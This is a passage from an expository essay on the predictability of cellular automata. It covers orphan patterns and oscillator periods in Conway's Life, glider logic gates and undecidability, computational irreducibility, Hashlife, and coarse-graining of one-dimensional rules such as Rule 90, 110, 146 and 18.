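The result may be narrower than Conway wanted. Salo and Törmä showed that part of the still life forces its own past, but left open whether a still life could do so for all its live cells. The impossibility also appears only at a certain size. Twenty gliders can build a still life around one unit of the same wallpaper, and in 2022 nobody knew whether they could build one around two.

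The same paper answers the generalized grandfather problem by showing that for every n some pattern has an nth predecessor but no (n + 1)st. The construction uses a different agar, in which any finite disturbance spreads by one column per tick forever. Changing one cell of this agar, running the rule for n ticks and cutting out a large enough patch around the disturbance produces such a pattern. Because the disturbance always widens at the same rate, its width limits its age, and the patch has no history longer than n ticks. The pattern can therefore appear on a board at tick n, but never later.

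### Growth without end

A finite pattern that stays inside some box forever must end up in a cycle. A box of B cells has only 2^B states, so one must recur within 2^B ticks, and the pattern repeats from then on. Eppstein (2009), in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, uses this to divide rules into those where every finite pattern ends in a cycle and those where some pattern escapes every box. The 2^B limit gives no useful estimate of when a cycle will start, since even a ten-by-ten box has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

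Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could increase its number of live cells without limit, and offered $50 for a proof or disproof. A glider is not a counterexample, because it eventually leaves any bounded region but always has five live cells. Two promising candidates were a gun and a puffer train, which would travel and leave debris behind. According to LibreTexts' *Conways conjecture*, a team led by Bill Gosper won the prize in 1970 with a glider gun, and Gosper also discovered the first puffer train.

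The gun uses the queen bee, the pattern that had gone unrecognized in the R-pentomino's debris. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) explains that after 15 ticks a queen bee reappears facing the other way, having dropped a beehive. After another 15 ticks it is back where it began and has dropped a second beehive, but then it runs into the first one and the cycle breaks down. Gosper found that two queen bees in the right positions can clear away each other's beehives. In the gun, two queen bees interact every 30 ticks, releasing a glider each time.

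Running the glider gun for 30 ticks is enough to show that it never stops. The board then holds the original gun plus a glider moving away from it. The next 30 ticks must go the same way, so every 30 ticks add another five cells. Conway had no such repeat to reason from with the R-pentomino.

Once people knew that unlimited growth was possible, they looked for the smallest starting pattern that produces it. Paul Callahan found a five-by-five pattern that grows forever, and the online lexicon *Conway's Game of Life* describes it as the only one of that size. In May 1998 Stephen Silver built one that was a single cell high and 12,470 cells long, and he shortened it to 5,447 cells the next day. That October, Callahan found the shortest such row, which is 39 cells long, through an exhaustive computer search.

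### Oscillators of every period

The blinker has period 2, and Conway's group found oscillators of periods 3 and 15 early on. Players long conjectured that Life has oscillators of every period, and Brown and colleagues completed the proof in 2023. They count only finite patterns, since an endless line of evenly spaced gliders can have any period from 14 up. They also exclude trivial combinations, such as a period-3 oscillator next to a period-4 one, which repeats every 12 ticks even though none of its cells has period 12.

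Long periods can be made by sending a signal round a closed track. In 1996 David Buckingham did this with the Herschel, a seven-cell active pattern that certain arrangements of still lifes can pass along and restore. A Herschel takes 724 ticks to go round one of these tracks. Four evenly spaced Herschels each reach the next one's position after 181 ticks, so the whole pattern has period 181. Buckingham's components gave every period from 61 up. At shorter periods, the next Herschel arrived before a component had recovered from the last.

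Mike Playle's discovery of the Snark in 2013 lowered the limit to 43. The Snark is a stable object that turns a glider through a right angle and is ready for another one 43 ticks later. Put four Snarks at the corners of a rectangular glider path, n diagonal steps by m. A glider takes four ticks per step and loses two ticks at each Snark, so one lap takes

```
4 × (2n + 2m) + 4 × 2  =  8(n + m + 1) ticks
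```

Eight evenly spaced gliders then give an oscillator of period n + m + 1. For example, n = 499 and m = 500 give period 1,000. The same construction works for any period from 43 up, because the corners are then too far apart to interfere with each other.

Players had known since Life's early days that only finitely many oscillator periods could be missing, even without a Snark. Theorists had argued that Life patterns can carry out any computation and build anything that colliding gliders can make. So a glider could hit a cluster of still lifes and set off a chain of collisions that builds a computer. The computer would fire a glider at a right angle, rebuild the cluster and destroy itself. Eight such reflectors would make a loop. The first explicit stable reflector, which Callahan built by simpler means, needed 4,840 ticks between gliders.

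No general construction covers the periods below 43, so people had to find those oscillators one at a time. At the turn of the millennium, twelve periods were still missing, including three that Snark loops or other methods later covered at 43 and above:

| Period | Year | How people filled it |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 2000 | A period-13 part and a period-3 part switch the same cell back and forth |
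| 27 | 2002 | A period-9 part makes a period-7 part skip one tick per cycle |
| 37, 51 | 2009 | Computer runs of random repeating wallpapers |
| 31 | 2010 | The same kind of search |
| 43, 53 | 2013 | Snark loops |
| 23 | 2019 | Hand construction from two copies of a near miss |
| 38 | 2022 | A wallpaper pattern from 2000, with a newly found border |
| 34 | 2022 | Search with symmetric copies of an active pattern |
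| 19 | 2023 | The same search program |
| 41 | 2023 | A loop of gliders and reflectors that depend on one another |

Mitchell Riley found oscillators of periods 34 and 19 using a program that places stable objects around a common active pattern, often adding a rotated copy of the pattern, and checks whether the arrangement ever recurs. Someone running such a search cannot choose the period in advance.

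In his work on period 41, Nico Brown first found active patterns that repeated every 41 ticks but did not send out the glider he needed. Several produced sparks, small groups of cells that soon die, so Brown changed his program to look for ways to use them. It found a reflector that falls apart unless gliders keep arriving on time. In the finished period-41 loop, each reflector supplies the gliders that keep the next one going.

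These discoveries took decades, but each can be checked in seconds, for example by running the period-41 pattern for 41 ticks and comparing the result with the start. The complete proof consists of one such pattern for each period below 43, plus the Snark argument.

It is still an open question which periods are possible if every cell of an oscillator must change with the full period, which rules out stable supporting cells. Brown and colleagues report constructions for all periods from 949 up, but nobody had settled even period 7. There is a similar gap for spaceships, because Conway's proof rules out speeds above the limit and general arguments guarantee all sufficiently slow speeds, but for speeds in between someone has to find each ship.

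### What can occur and what will turn up

These existence proofs don't show how likely the structure is to appear on a real board. Eppstein gives the example of a glider gun in the middle of an otherwise empty square a million cells wide. This arrangement occurs infinitely often on an infinite random board, but the chance of finding it at any given place is 1 in 2 to the power of a trillion, and writing out that power of 2 would take about 300 billion digits. A gun doesn't need that much empty space to work, but random starts still produce one extremely rarely.

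Impossibility proofs are more useful to a forecaster because they hold for every starting state. They too can conflict with what experience suggests. Eker's orphan specifies 88 cells, so a random arrangement of those cells has a 1 in 2⁸⁸ chance of matching it, or about 1 in 3 × 10²⁶. A random starting board with vastly more than 2⁸⁸ cells almost certainly contains a copy, which makes the board a Garden of Eden. From the first tick onward, the board can never contain a copy.

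Conway made the same point in his 1992 letter, warning that "Experience is a bad guide to large configurations". He wrote that almost all large patterns are orphans. He also thought that almost all large patterns probably grow forever, though he had no proof of that. Someone watching Life would instead conclude that orphans don't exist and that nearly everything dies down before long.

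## Outcomes that no general method can foretell

The proofs so far each settle one pattern or one narrow question. No single procedure can determine, for every finite starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, because people can build computers out of gliders.

### Logic gates made of gliders

Rennard, in *Implementation of logical functions in the Game of Life*, builds logic gates from glider guns and eaters. An eater is a small stable pattern that absorbs a glider and then recovers its shape. A signal is on when gliders travel along a path, one every 30 ticks, and off when the path is empty. Each input is a gun with an eater in front of it. Turning on one particular cell next to the eater destroys the eater within nine ticks and lets the stream through.

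The gates work because two gliders that meet at a right angle, with the right timing, destroy each other and leave no debris. A NOT gate has one input, A, and a gun that fires gliders across A's path toward the output. If A is off, the gun's gliders reach the output and turn it on. If A is on, its gliders destroy the gun's gliders and the output stays off.

In an AND gate, the gun's stream crosses A's path first and then B's, and the output lies at the end of B's path:

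| A | B | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | The gun's gliders cross both empty paths and end in an eater | off |
| on | off | A's gliders destroy the gun's, but B sends none | off |
| off | on | The gun's gliders destroy B's | off |
| on | on | A's gliders destroy the gun's, so B's get through | on |

An OR gate uses a second gun, which supplies the output stream unless the first gun's gliders destroy it. Either input can remove the first gun's gliders. Rennard then feeds the output of one gate into the next to build a circuit that adds binary numbers. *Minimal Glider-Gun in a 2D Cellular Automaton* (2017) presents the same three gates in an automaton other than Life, also built from guns and eaters.

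### From gates to the halting problem

Gates alone make circuits of a fixed size, but a general-purpose computer also needs memory that can grow without limit. Conway's design stores a number as the distance between a block and the rest of the machine. One volley of gliders pushes the block outwards to add one, and another pulls it back to subtract one. A machine can run any computer program, though very slowly, if it can add one to a few such numbers, subtract one from them and test whether they are zero. In 2011 Paul Rendell described a Life pattern that works as a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program.

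Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it stops if H's answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if H's answer is "stops". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

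To carry this over to Life, we translate a program into a pattern that runs it and design the pattern to destroy itself, leaving an empty board, if the program stops. The pattern then dies out if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given pattern dies out would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Nor can any algorithm tell whether any given pattern will grow without limit or produce some particular object, since we can design the pattern to do either when the program stops.

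If a Life pattern dies out, running it will eventually show this. But for any fixed set of axioms that prove only true statements, some Life pattern lasts forever although nobody can prove it from those axioms. Otherwise, we could run any pattern while searching through all possible proofs that it survives, and one of the two would always settle whether it dies out, which no general method can do. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, make the same point about Turing machines that never stop.

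No formula can give a number of ticks after which any surviving pattern of a given size will never die out. If one could, we could run any pattern for that many ticks and find out whether it ever dies out, which no general method can do. The longest lifetimes of patterns that die out must therefore grow with pattern size faster than any function that a computer can calculate.

### What the halting argument leaves open

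The argument is about the set of all patterns and does not show that any particular pattern is unpredictable. The fates of the R-pentomino and of every lone glider, block and gun are known. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that many algorithms may still each work for a broad class of cases.

On a finite grid, every question about a pattern's future can be answered in principle, because the pattern eventually enters a cycle and can be run until it repeats. Questions with a deadline are also decidable. For example, running a pattern for 1,000 ticks shows whether it is still alive at tick 1,000.

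Such questions can still be very hard. Salo and Törmä, whose self-forcing still life appeared in the last section, studied reachability, the problem of deciding, for two patterns that fill the same finite region, whether some board that contains the first there could later contain the second in the same place. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of the input's size. No known method solves such problems in time that also grows only as a power of the size. Earlier ways of building computers in Life needed the surrounding board to be empty, or at least not to interfere. Self-forcing patches protect the computation however the rest of the board is filled.

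Working out a pattern's previous step can be hard too. Salo and Törmä first showed that a finite check can always determine whether a finite pattern on an empty board has a predecessor. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) then shows that the question is NP-complete. A proposed predecessor is easy to check, but finding out whether one exists is as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

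Their proof turns logic circuits into Life patterns in which nothing moves. A wire is a line of live cells two cells thick. Its possible predecessors include three striped patterns that differ only in where the stripes start. If one of these appears in part of the wire, it must continue along the whole wire. Two of them represent 0 and 1. Other patterns join the wires so that their predecessors follow the rules of logic gates. The complete pattern has a predecessor exactly when some choice of inputs turns the circuit's output on.

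The same technique shows that no algorithm can determine, for every infinite board made by repeating a rectangle, whether the board has a predecessor, even though such a board has a short description. Salo and Törmä encode tiles that must match along their edges, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary set of such tiles can cover the plane. They also give a board that repeats every 6,210 cells in one direction and every 37,800 in the other. It has predecessors, but none of them repeats.

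### Patterns that can still appear late

Some boards, such as those containing an orphan, can occur only near the start of a run. A board belongs to a cellular automaton's limit set if it can occur arbitrarily late, meaning that for every n, some starting board produces it after n ticks. All still lifes and oscillators belong to the limit set. Salo and Törmä proved in 2022 that telling whether a given finite pattern occurs in Life's limit set is also PSPACE-hard. The problem may be undecidable, as it is for some one-dimensional automata.

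Individual theorems about the limit set are still possible. *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (Gan, Li and Zhu, September 2026) proves that two particular patterns can each occur arbitrarily late, but that no board in the limit set contains both, however far apart they are.

The first pattern is a marker of 3,959 cells, and the second is the same marker rotated 90 degrees. If a board contains the first marker, so does every board that could have led to it two ticks earlier. The marker includes a vertical lane three cells wide, which must have been longer in the past, by at least four more rows at each end for every further four ticks back. The rotated marker has a horizontal lane that must have been longer in the same way. If both markers were on one board with a long enough history, the two lanes would have crossed earlier. But the lanes require different states for at least one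 cell in the square where they cross, so no board with both markers can have a history that long.

This gives a forecast for every starting board, including ones far too complex to analyse. From tick 1,000 onwards, the two markers cannot lie within 1,020 rows and 1,020 columns of each other. Conversely, finding both on a board limits how long the board can have been running.

Jarkko Kari proved more generally in 1994 that every nontrivial property of limit sets (one that some limit sets have and others do not) is undecidable from an automaton's rule. For instance, no algorithm can determine for all rules whether every board eventually goes blank.

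*Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (Guillon and Richard, 2010) strengthened this result for one-dimensional automata with two states. The proof relies on the fact that no general algorithm can tell whether a given automaton N always dies. It constructs a second automaton that runs N alongside other patterns and erases those patterns where N dies. The extra patterns can survive indefinitely only if N can, so a test for almost any property of the limit set could be used to determine whether N always dies. The one exception is whether every row has a predecessor, which an algorithm can determine in one dimension but not in two.

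*Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) proves the same result for the smaller set of boards that typical starting boards approach, in a topological sense of "typical", so the result does not depend on unusual starting boards. Di Lena and Margara (2009) note in *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* that Kari's theorem has no full equivalent for how an automaton behaves within its limit set. However, many properties of this behavior are still undecidable, including whether the rule leaves every board in the limit set unchanged.

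Kari's theorem rules out a single method that works for every rule, but someone interested only in the Game of Life can still look for a proof about that rule.

### Computational irreducibility

Undecidability concerns what a system does over unlimited time, whereas computational irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to find the system's state at a given time. We can always find that state by running the system, but Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

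Wolfram argues from universality. A universal system can imitate any other system, including one designed to predict it faster than it runs. He argues that a predictor that could always outrun the universal system would therefore, in effect, have to outrun itself.

Zwirn and Delahaye found that both the argument and the definition need correcting. For any single outcome, the fastest program prints the answer, so a useful definition has to cover infinitely many time steps. The number of steps a computation takes also depends on the machine. To check whether a string of length n reads the same in both directions, a Turing machine with one tape needs a number of steps proportional to n², while a machine with two tapes needs a number proportional to n. Machines can do the work of several steps in one, so the definition has to ignore constant factors.

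A version of Wolfram's claim has been proved. No machine can speed up a universal Turing machine on every program by more than a factor of about (log n)². The proof uses functions that a machine can compute in about n²(log n)² steps but not in n². A universal machine can run the program for such a function with little extra work, so a larger speed-up would compute the function faster than is possible. Because the limit applies only to speeding up all programs at once, individual programs may still have shortcuts.

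Defining irreducibility for a single process is harder. Requiring every method to pass through exactly the same states as the system would be too strict, because a method could compute slightly altered states one after another and correct only the last, which would hardly count as a shortcut. Zwirn developed a more rigorous definition, both with Delahaye and in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013). Let f(n) be the state after n steps. The function f is irreducible if every method of computing f(n) must first produce approximations of f(1), f(2) and so on in order. An approximation counts only if it can be turned into the true state in roughly the average time per step of the fastest step-by-step method. It follows that no method can compute f(n) faster than the fastest step-by-step one.

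By this definition, the R-pentomino is not irreducible, because a program can store its first 1,103 generations and use a simple formula for everything after that. The same applies to Langton's ant, an automaton in which an "ant" turns left on white squares and right on black ones, flips the square's colour and moves forward one square. On a blank grid, the ant wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a 104-step cycle that carries it away in a straight line. Irreducibility fits processes that never settle, or questions about a whole family of starting patterns.

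Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, reports that nobody has proved that any function meets the definition. One of his candidates counts how many of the first n Life patterns in some fixed list are still alive after n ticks. The question is hard even for very simple rules. According to MathWorld, Wolfram offered $10,000 in 2019 for settling how much computation it takes to find the value of a cell in the centre column of Rule 30, a one-dimensional automaton.

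### Rule 90: a shortcut behind an irregular pattern

Rule 30 is one of 256 automata in which the cells form a row and each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of states, and a rule gives a result for each. Reading those eight results as a binary number gives the rule's number.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbours is live. A single live cell grows into a nested pattern of triangles, though individual rows can look irregular. A random start produces a pattern that looks disordered throughout. But *A Dissection of NKS* (2013), citing Wolfram's book, notes that Rule 90 has a shortcut.

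In Pascal's triangle, each number is the sum of the two above it. Rule 90 does the same sum but keeps only whether the result is odd or even. So after t steps from a single live cell, the cell x places to the right is live exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient

```
C(t, k),  with k = (t + x)/2
```

is odd. We don't need to calculate this coefficient, which may be enormous. It is odd exactly when every power of 2 in the binary form of k also appears in that of t.

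For example, the cell 40 places to the right at step 1,000 has k = 520 = 512 + 8 and t = 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Both parts of k appear in the sum for t, so the cell is live. Two places further right, k = 521 = 512 + 8 + 1, and the sum for t does not include 1, so that cell is dead. Each check compares ten binary digits instead of computing about a million cell updates.

The shortcut also works for other starting patterns, because the effects of separate live cells add up, with pairs of effects on the same cell cancelling. After 1,024 steps, for instance, a cell is live if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was live at the start. An irregular appearance is therefore poor evidence of irreducibility.

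### Rule 110: a universal row of cells

Under Rule 110, a cell is live at the next step unless the three cells it depends on are all live, all dead, or live only on the left. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal, so the halting problem limits what can be predicted about its unlimited future, as it does in Life.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 for a given number of steps is P-complete. Running the automaton solves the problem in reasonable (polynomial) time, but it is among the hardest problems that can be solved that fast. If many processors working in parallel could always predict Rule 110 in drastically fewer steps, they could do the same for every problem that one processor can solve in polynomial time. Most specialists doubt this, but nobody has proved it impossible. P-completeness is therefore good evidence against a shortcut like Rule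 90's, but it does not prove that Rule 110 is irreducible.

Knowing how each cell behaves may give little warning of what the cells do together. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) arranged three rules in a repeating order along a row, so that every third cell followed the same one. Each rule on its own produces only frozen or simply repeating patterns, but together they reproduce one step of Rule 110 every three steps, with three cells standing for each Rule 110 cell. The starting row does not need careful preparation, since between 91% and 100% of random starts eventually locked into this behaviour on rows that represented at least 256 Rule 110 cells.

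### Hashlife: long jumps through regular patterns

Life is universal, yet people routinely run some Life patterns for trillions of ticks using Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984.

Hashlife relies on Life's speed limit of one cell per tick. In a square block 1,024 cells wide, the central 512-by-512 square has a margin of 256 cells on every side, so the block alone determines that square's state 256 ticks later. Hashlife computes that state once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same block appears again, anywhere on the board. It builds the results for large blocks from those for smaller ones, and each doubling of the width doubles the number of ticks it can skip.

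A glider gun and its stream contain few different blocks, so after the first few cycles Hashlife can look up almost every result. In an active soup, large blocks rarely repeat, so Hashlife gains little and can even be slower than an ordinary simulation because of the extra bookkeeping.

Whether a shortcut exists can therefore depend on the starting pattern as well as the rule. This doesn't conflict with Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem, which limits what a method can gain across all programs.

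### How exact a forecast has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that a computationally irreducible system is not necessarily unpredictable. If the irreducibility comes from the halting problem, it rules out only a method that works in every case. If it comes from the growth of computing time, it is guaranteed to matter only for large enough inputs, because a method that is slower on those can be faster on small ones. If a forecast requires solving an NP-hard problem, approximate solutions may be quick and good enough. Forecasters can also leave out details by coarse-graining.

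In practice, he says, people judge predictions on a scale. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who is right about rain on 60% of days scores 0.48 if they always state 60% confidence, and 0.66 if they always state 90%. No scientific forecast of a real system is perfectly accurate, certain and complete.

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that this creates a dilemma for theories that base emergence on irreducibility, such as Bedau's weak emergence. If prediction has to be perfect, every natural phenomenon is unpredictable and therefore emergent, so the term distinguishes nothing. If good approximations count, irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability, and someone has to choose how accurate an approximation must be. Emergence would then depend partly on the observer, which these theories were meant to avoid. He argues that measuring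 emergence by the amount of simulation needed doesn't remove the problem, because that amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step.

Exact prediction is common in cellular automata, so requiring it does not make every outcome there emergent. We can calculate exactly where a lone glider will be after 400 ticks, or whether a particular Rule 90 cell will be live at step 1,000. Some questions also have no approximate answer, such as whether a pattern eventually dies out, and an approximate description of the board may not be enough to settle them.

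Zwirn offers a related defence in a 2023 paper, although it doesn't discuss Tabatabaei Ghomi. He separates the objective absence of a shortcut from the surprise people feel, which depends on how many steps they can follow in their heads. This would keep the definition independent of the observer, provided irreducible processes exist.

The reply successfully defends the concept for automata, but Tabatabaei Ghomi is still right about forecasting. Someone who knows that most random fields produce a glider within a hundred steps can usually forecast one correctly in the next field, whether or not there is a shortcut. His objection is also stronger for physical and social systems, where nobody knows the exact starting state.

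*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and treats irreducibility as a failure to find the right variables. Its example is the air in a room, whose molecules move chaotically but whose pressure follows a simple law. That law does not predict where a given molecule will be, and no choice of variables could yield an algorithm that decides which Life patterns die out.

### Forecasters who see three cells

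A forecast can also fail because the forecaster sees too little, even when the calculation is easy. Toole and Page, in *Predicting Cellular Automata*, measured this for all 256 one-dimensional rules, using rings of 20 cells with random starts. A simulated agent saw the starting states of one cell and its two neighbours and had to predict that cell's state 53 steps later. During 1,000 training runs, the agent counted how often each of the eight possible starting patterns led to a live or a dead cell. In 500 test runs, it then predicted the more frequent result for the pattern it saw.

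Wolfram sorts the rules into four classes by appearance, and the agent's average accuracy varied between them:

| Class | Typical behaviour | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I | Settles into a uniform state | 99.8% |
| II | Settles into simple fixed or repeating structures | 75.9% |
| III | Looks random | 54.5% |
| IV | Mixes order and disorder | 55.4% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. Taking a majority vote with up to four more agents that observed neighbouring or randomly chosen cells made no meaningful difference on average. Under Rule 232, where each cell joins the majority among itself and its neighbours, a vote among three agents was right 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the central agent alone. The two extra agents were less accurate, and their errors were not independent.

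The agent's accuracy varied most on the orderly class II rules. Under Rule 170, every cell copies its right-hand neighbour, so the pattern moves left and anyone who can see the full ring can predict it perfectly. But after 53 steps on a ring of 20, the cell holds a state from 13 places away, which the agent never saw, and the agent's accuracy was about 50%. Under Rule 2, the agent did better without any useful local information. Only about one cell in eight is live in the long run, so always predicting "dead" is right 87.5% of the time.

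Low accuracy in this experiment therefore doesn't show that a rule is irreducible. Tabatabaei Ghomi lists Rule 90 in class III, and the agent can do no better than chance on it. Yet the shortcut for Rule 90 gives an exact answer for this ring. After 53 steps, a cell is live if an odd number of the four cells three and five places away on each side were live at the start. An agent who saw those four cells instead of the nearest three would be right every time.

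## Larger-scale descriptions that make prediction possible again

The agent in Toole and Page's experiment could not choose which cells it saw, but a forecaster who has the whole row and too little computing power to run it can choose which details to ignore. Some choices leave a simpler system that is easy to run, though it is hard to find one that still answers a worthwhile question.

### Blocks that follow a rule of their own

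The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for such simpler systems among the 256 one-dimensional rules. Their method, coarse-graining, replaces each block of N cells with a single coarse cell. A mapping assigns a coarse state to every possible block, and at least two different blocks must share a state, so some detail is always lost. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) accepts a mapping only if the coarse cells obey a rule of their own:

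```
map(run the original rule for N × t steps)  =  run the coarse rule for t steps(map the start)
```

For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then mapping the result to the coarse description must give exactly the same row as mapping first and then running the coarse rule for one step. One coarse step covers N original steps because an influence that travels one cell per step needs N steps to cross a block of N cells.

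One of their examples is Rule 146, which produces disordered-looking patterns. A cell is live at the next step if the three cells it depends on are all live, live only on the left, or live only on the right. Group the cells in threes, and call a coarse cell live only if all three of its cells are live. Here 1 is live, 0 is dead, and a dash marks a cell that depends on something outside the row shown:

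```
          Rule 146                  coarse cells
step 0    010 111 111 111 100       0 1 1 1 0
step 1    -00 011 111 111 01-
step 2    --0 101 111 110 0--
step 3    --- 000 111 101 ---       - 0 1 0 -
```

The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell is live only if it and both its neighbours were live. Applying that rule once to 0 1 1 1 0 gives 0 1 0 in the middle, which matches the blocks at step 3.

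This always works because only five live cells in a row can produce three live cells in a row. If the first three of the five were 100, the middle three would have to be 001, and the last three would then begin with 01, which always gives a dead cell. If the first three were 001, the middle three would begin with 01 and also give a dead cell. So three live cells need five live cells one step earlier, seven the step before that, and nine at the start, which is three full blocks.

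The coarse row no longer distinguishes 000 from 101. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this a loss of relevant detail, because swapping one block for the other can cause changes that keep spreading through the original row, even though the coarse row stays the same. Other mappings lose only irrelevant detail, meaning differences that soon die out. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives such a mapping for Rule 146. It uses blocks of six cells and reduces their 64 possible states only to 62, so it simplifies the description very little.

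Rule 128 is easy to forecast, since every live stretch loses one coarse cell at each end per step. In a random row, a block of three is fully live with probability 1/8, and a coarse cell is still live after two coarse steps only if five neighbouring blocks all started fully live, which has a probability of 1 in 32,768. The coarse forecast is therefore soon that almost no block is fully live. This is exactly right, but it leaves out all the disorder that made Rule 146 hard to predict.

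Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules. The sixteen they could not simplify were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them with left and right, live and dead, or both exchanged. Some of the successes are trivial. Rule 110, the universal rule from the last section, reduces to Rule 0, under which every cell dies in one step. This works because the sequence 01010 is an orphan, meaning that no row can produce it. If that block counts as live and every other block as dead, the coarse row is empty from the first coarse step onwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that a computationally irreducible system can be predictable at a coarser level, but for Rule 110 they can predict only that 01010 will never appear after the starting row.

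Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton with fourteen states. Its inventors had left part of the rule table open, and when Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with "keep the present state", the automaton had a coarse version in which no cell ever changes. That version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. Rule 184 is a more practical example. It works like a one-lane road, where a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. If we group cells in pairs and record only how many cars each pair holds, the pairs obey an exact three-state rule. We can run that rule to predict where the jams will be without knowing which cell of a half-full pair holds the car.

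The sixteen failures may only reflect a lack of computing power. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every mapping to two states for blocks of up to four cells. Blocks of four have 65,534 such mappings, and blocks of five have about four billion. They conjecture that almost every rule simplifies if the blocks are large enough. The table for large blocks is enormous, but it contains no more information than the short rule that generates it, so it is full of regularities. With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules simplified, whereas only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state rules does. They have not proved the conjecture, and part of their evidence comes from orphan blocks like 01010, so it could be true but of little use for prediction.

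### Rule 18: a regular background with wandering boundaries

Fixed blocks are poorly suited to tracking moving structures. In the 1990s James Hanson and James Crutchfield developed a description of automata in terms of domains and particles. A domain is a kind of background that has the same structure all along the row and that the rule turns back into itself after a fixed number of steps. A particle is a narrow boundary between two stretches of domain.

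Under Rule 18, a cell is live at the next step only if it is dead now and has exactly one live neighbour. Random starting states produce patterns that look like noise. *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* (Pita, 2026) explains that Hanson and Crutchfield's method finds a single domain in these patterns, in which every second cell is dead and the cells in between can be live or dead.

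This domain sustains itself. Each in-between cell has two dead neighbours, so it will be dead at the next step. Each of the other cells is dead now and becomes live if exactly one of its neighbours is live. The new row again has every second cell dead, with the pattern shifted by one place. Rule 18 therefore gives the same result as Rule 90 inside the domain, and the shortcut for Rule 90 applies. If all the cells that can influence a given cell in the next 1,000 steps belong to one domain, we can calculate its state at step 1,000 directly.

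A random row is not all in step, though. The dead cells may occupy the even positions in one stretch and the odd positions in the next, which leaves a mismatch where the stretches meet. For example, two adjacent live cells on an otherwise dead row become 1001 and then 101101. Each half of 101101 alternates properly, but the two halves do not fit together. This mismatch stays in the middle because the starting row is symmetric. In an irregular row, a mismatch wanders left and right, and two mismatches can cancel when they meet, because two shifts of one place put the pattern back in step.

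Pita describes the boundaries as performing random walks, though the surrounding cells determine every move and anyone who knows the full row can compute the path. Someone who knows only a boundary's current position has to treat those cells as random and can give only probabilities for where it will go.

### What a collision can produce

Many particles, unlike those of Rule 18, repeat in a fixed cycle as they travel. Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, proved a limit on how many different outcomes a collision between two such particles can have:

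```
number of outcomes  ≤  P₁ × P₂ × v / (T × S)
```

The two particles repeat every P₁ and P₂ steps, respectively, and the gap between them shrinks by v cells per step. The background between them repeats every T steps and every S cells.

Their example from Rule 110 shows where the formula comes from. One particle moves 4 cells left every 15 steps, and a faster one behind it moves 14 cells left every 42 steps. The background is the same at every step and repeats every 14 cells. After 210 steps, both particles are back at the same points in their cycles, and the gap between them has shrunk by 14 cells. For given points in the two cycles, the possible gaps differ by multiples of 14 cells because of the background, so a wider gap only delays the same collision. There are 15 × 42 = 630 combinations of points in the two cycles, and an approaching pair passes through 210 of them before repeating,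 so there are three different approaches, as the formula predicts. When Hordijk and colleagues ran them, each had a different outcome.

Running those three collisions is enough to predict how every isolated collision between the two particles will end, but predicting when one will happen still requires knowing where the particles are.

The cycles have to be counted relative to the background. Rule 54 has two particles that look the same at every step, but because the background alternates, each one repeats only every two steps. Using a period of 2 instead of 1 for each particle raises the limit from one quarter of an outcome to one.

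Particles that approach each other in different ways can also produce the same outcome. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects rules, produced an automaton whose cells come to blink in unison. For two of its particles, the formula allows 14 outcomes, but an exhaustive check found only four: both particles vanish, they merge into a third type, they turn into two copies of one of them, or they emerge in reverse order. The theorem doesn't predict which of these will happen, and it applies only to particles that someone has already identified.

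### Reading structure from the rule table

Researchers usually find domains and particles by running an automaton and examining the output. Pita tries to find them from the rule table alone, by working out which inputs determine each cell's next state. Under Rule 18, a live cell always dies, so its own state is enough to determine its next one. A cell with two dead neighbours or two live ones will be dead at the next step whatever its own state, and only a birth requires knowing all three cells.

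Two neighbouring cells share two inputs, their own states. Pita defines a tile as a pair of minimal conditions, one for each neighbour, that do not contradict each other. The neighbours are coupled if both conditions need the same shared cell, and decoupled otherwise. Together the two neighbours depend on four cells, which gives sixteen cases, each classified using the conditions that need the fewest cells. In Rule 18, eleven cases are always coupled and five are always decoupled. In Rule 30, twelve are always coupled, four depend on a choice between equally short conditions, and none are always decoupled.

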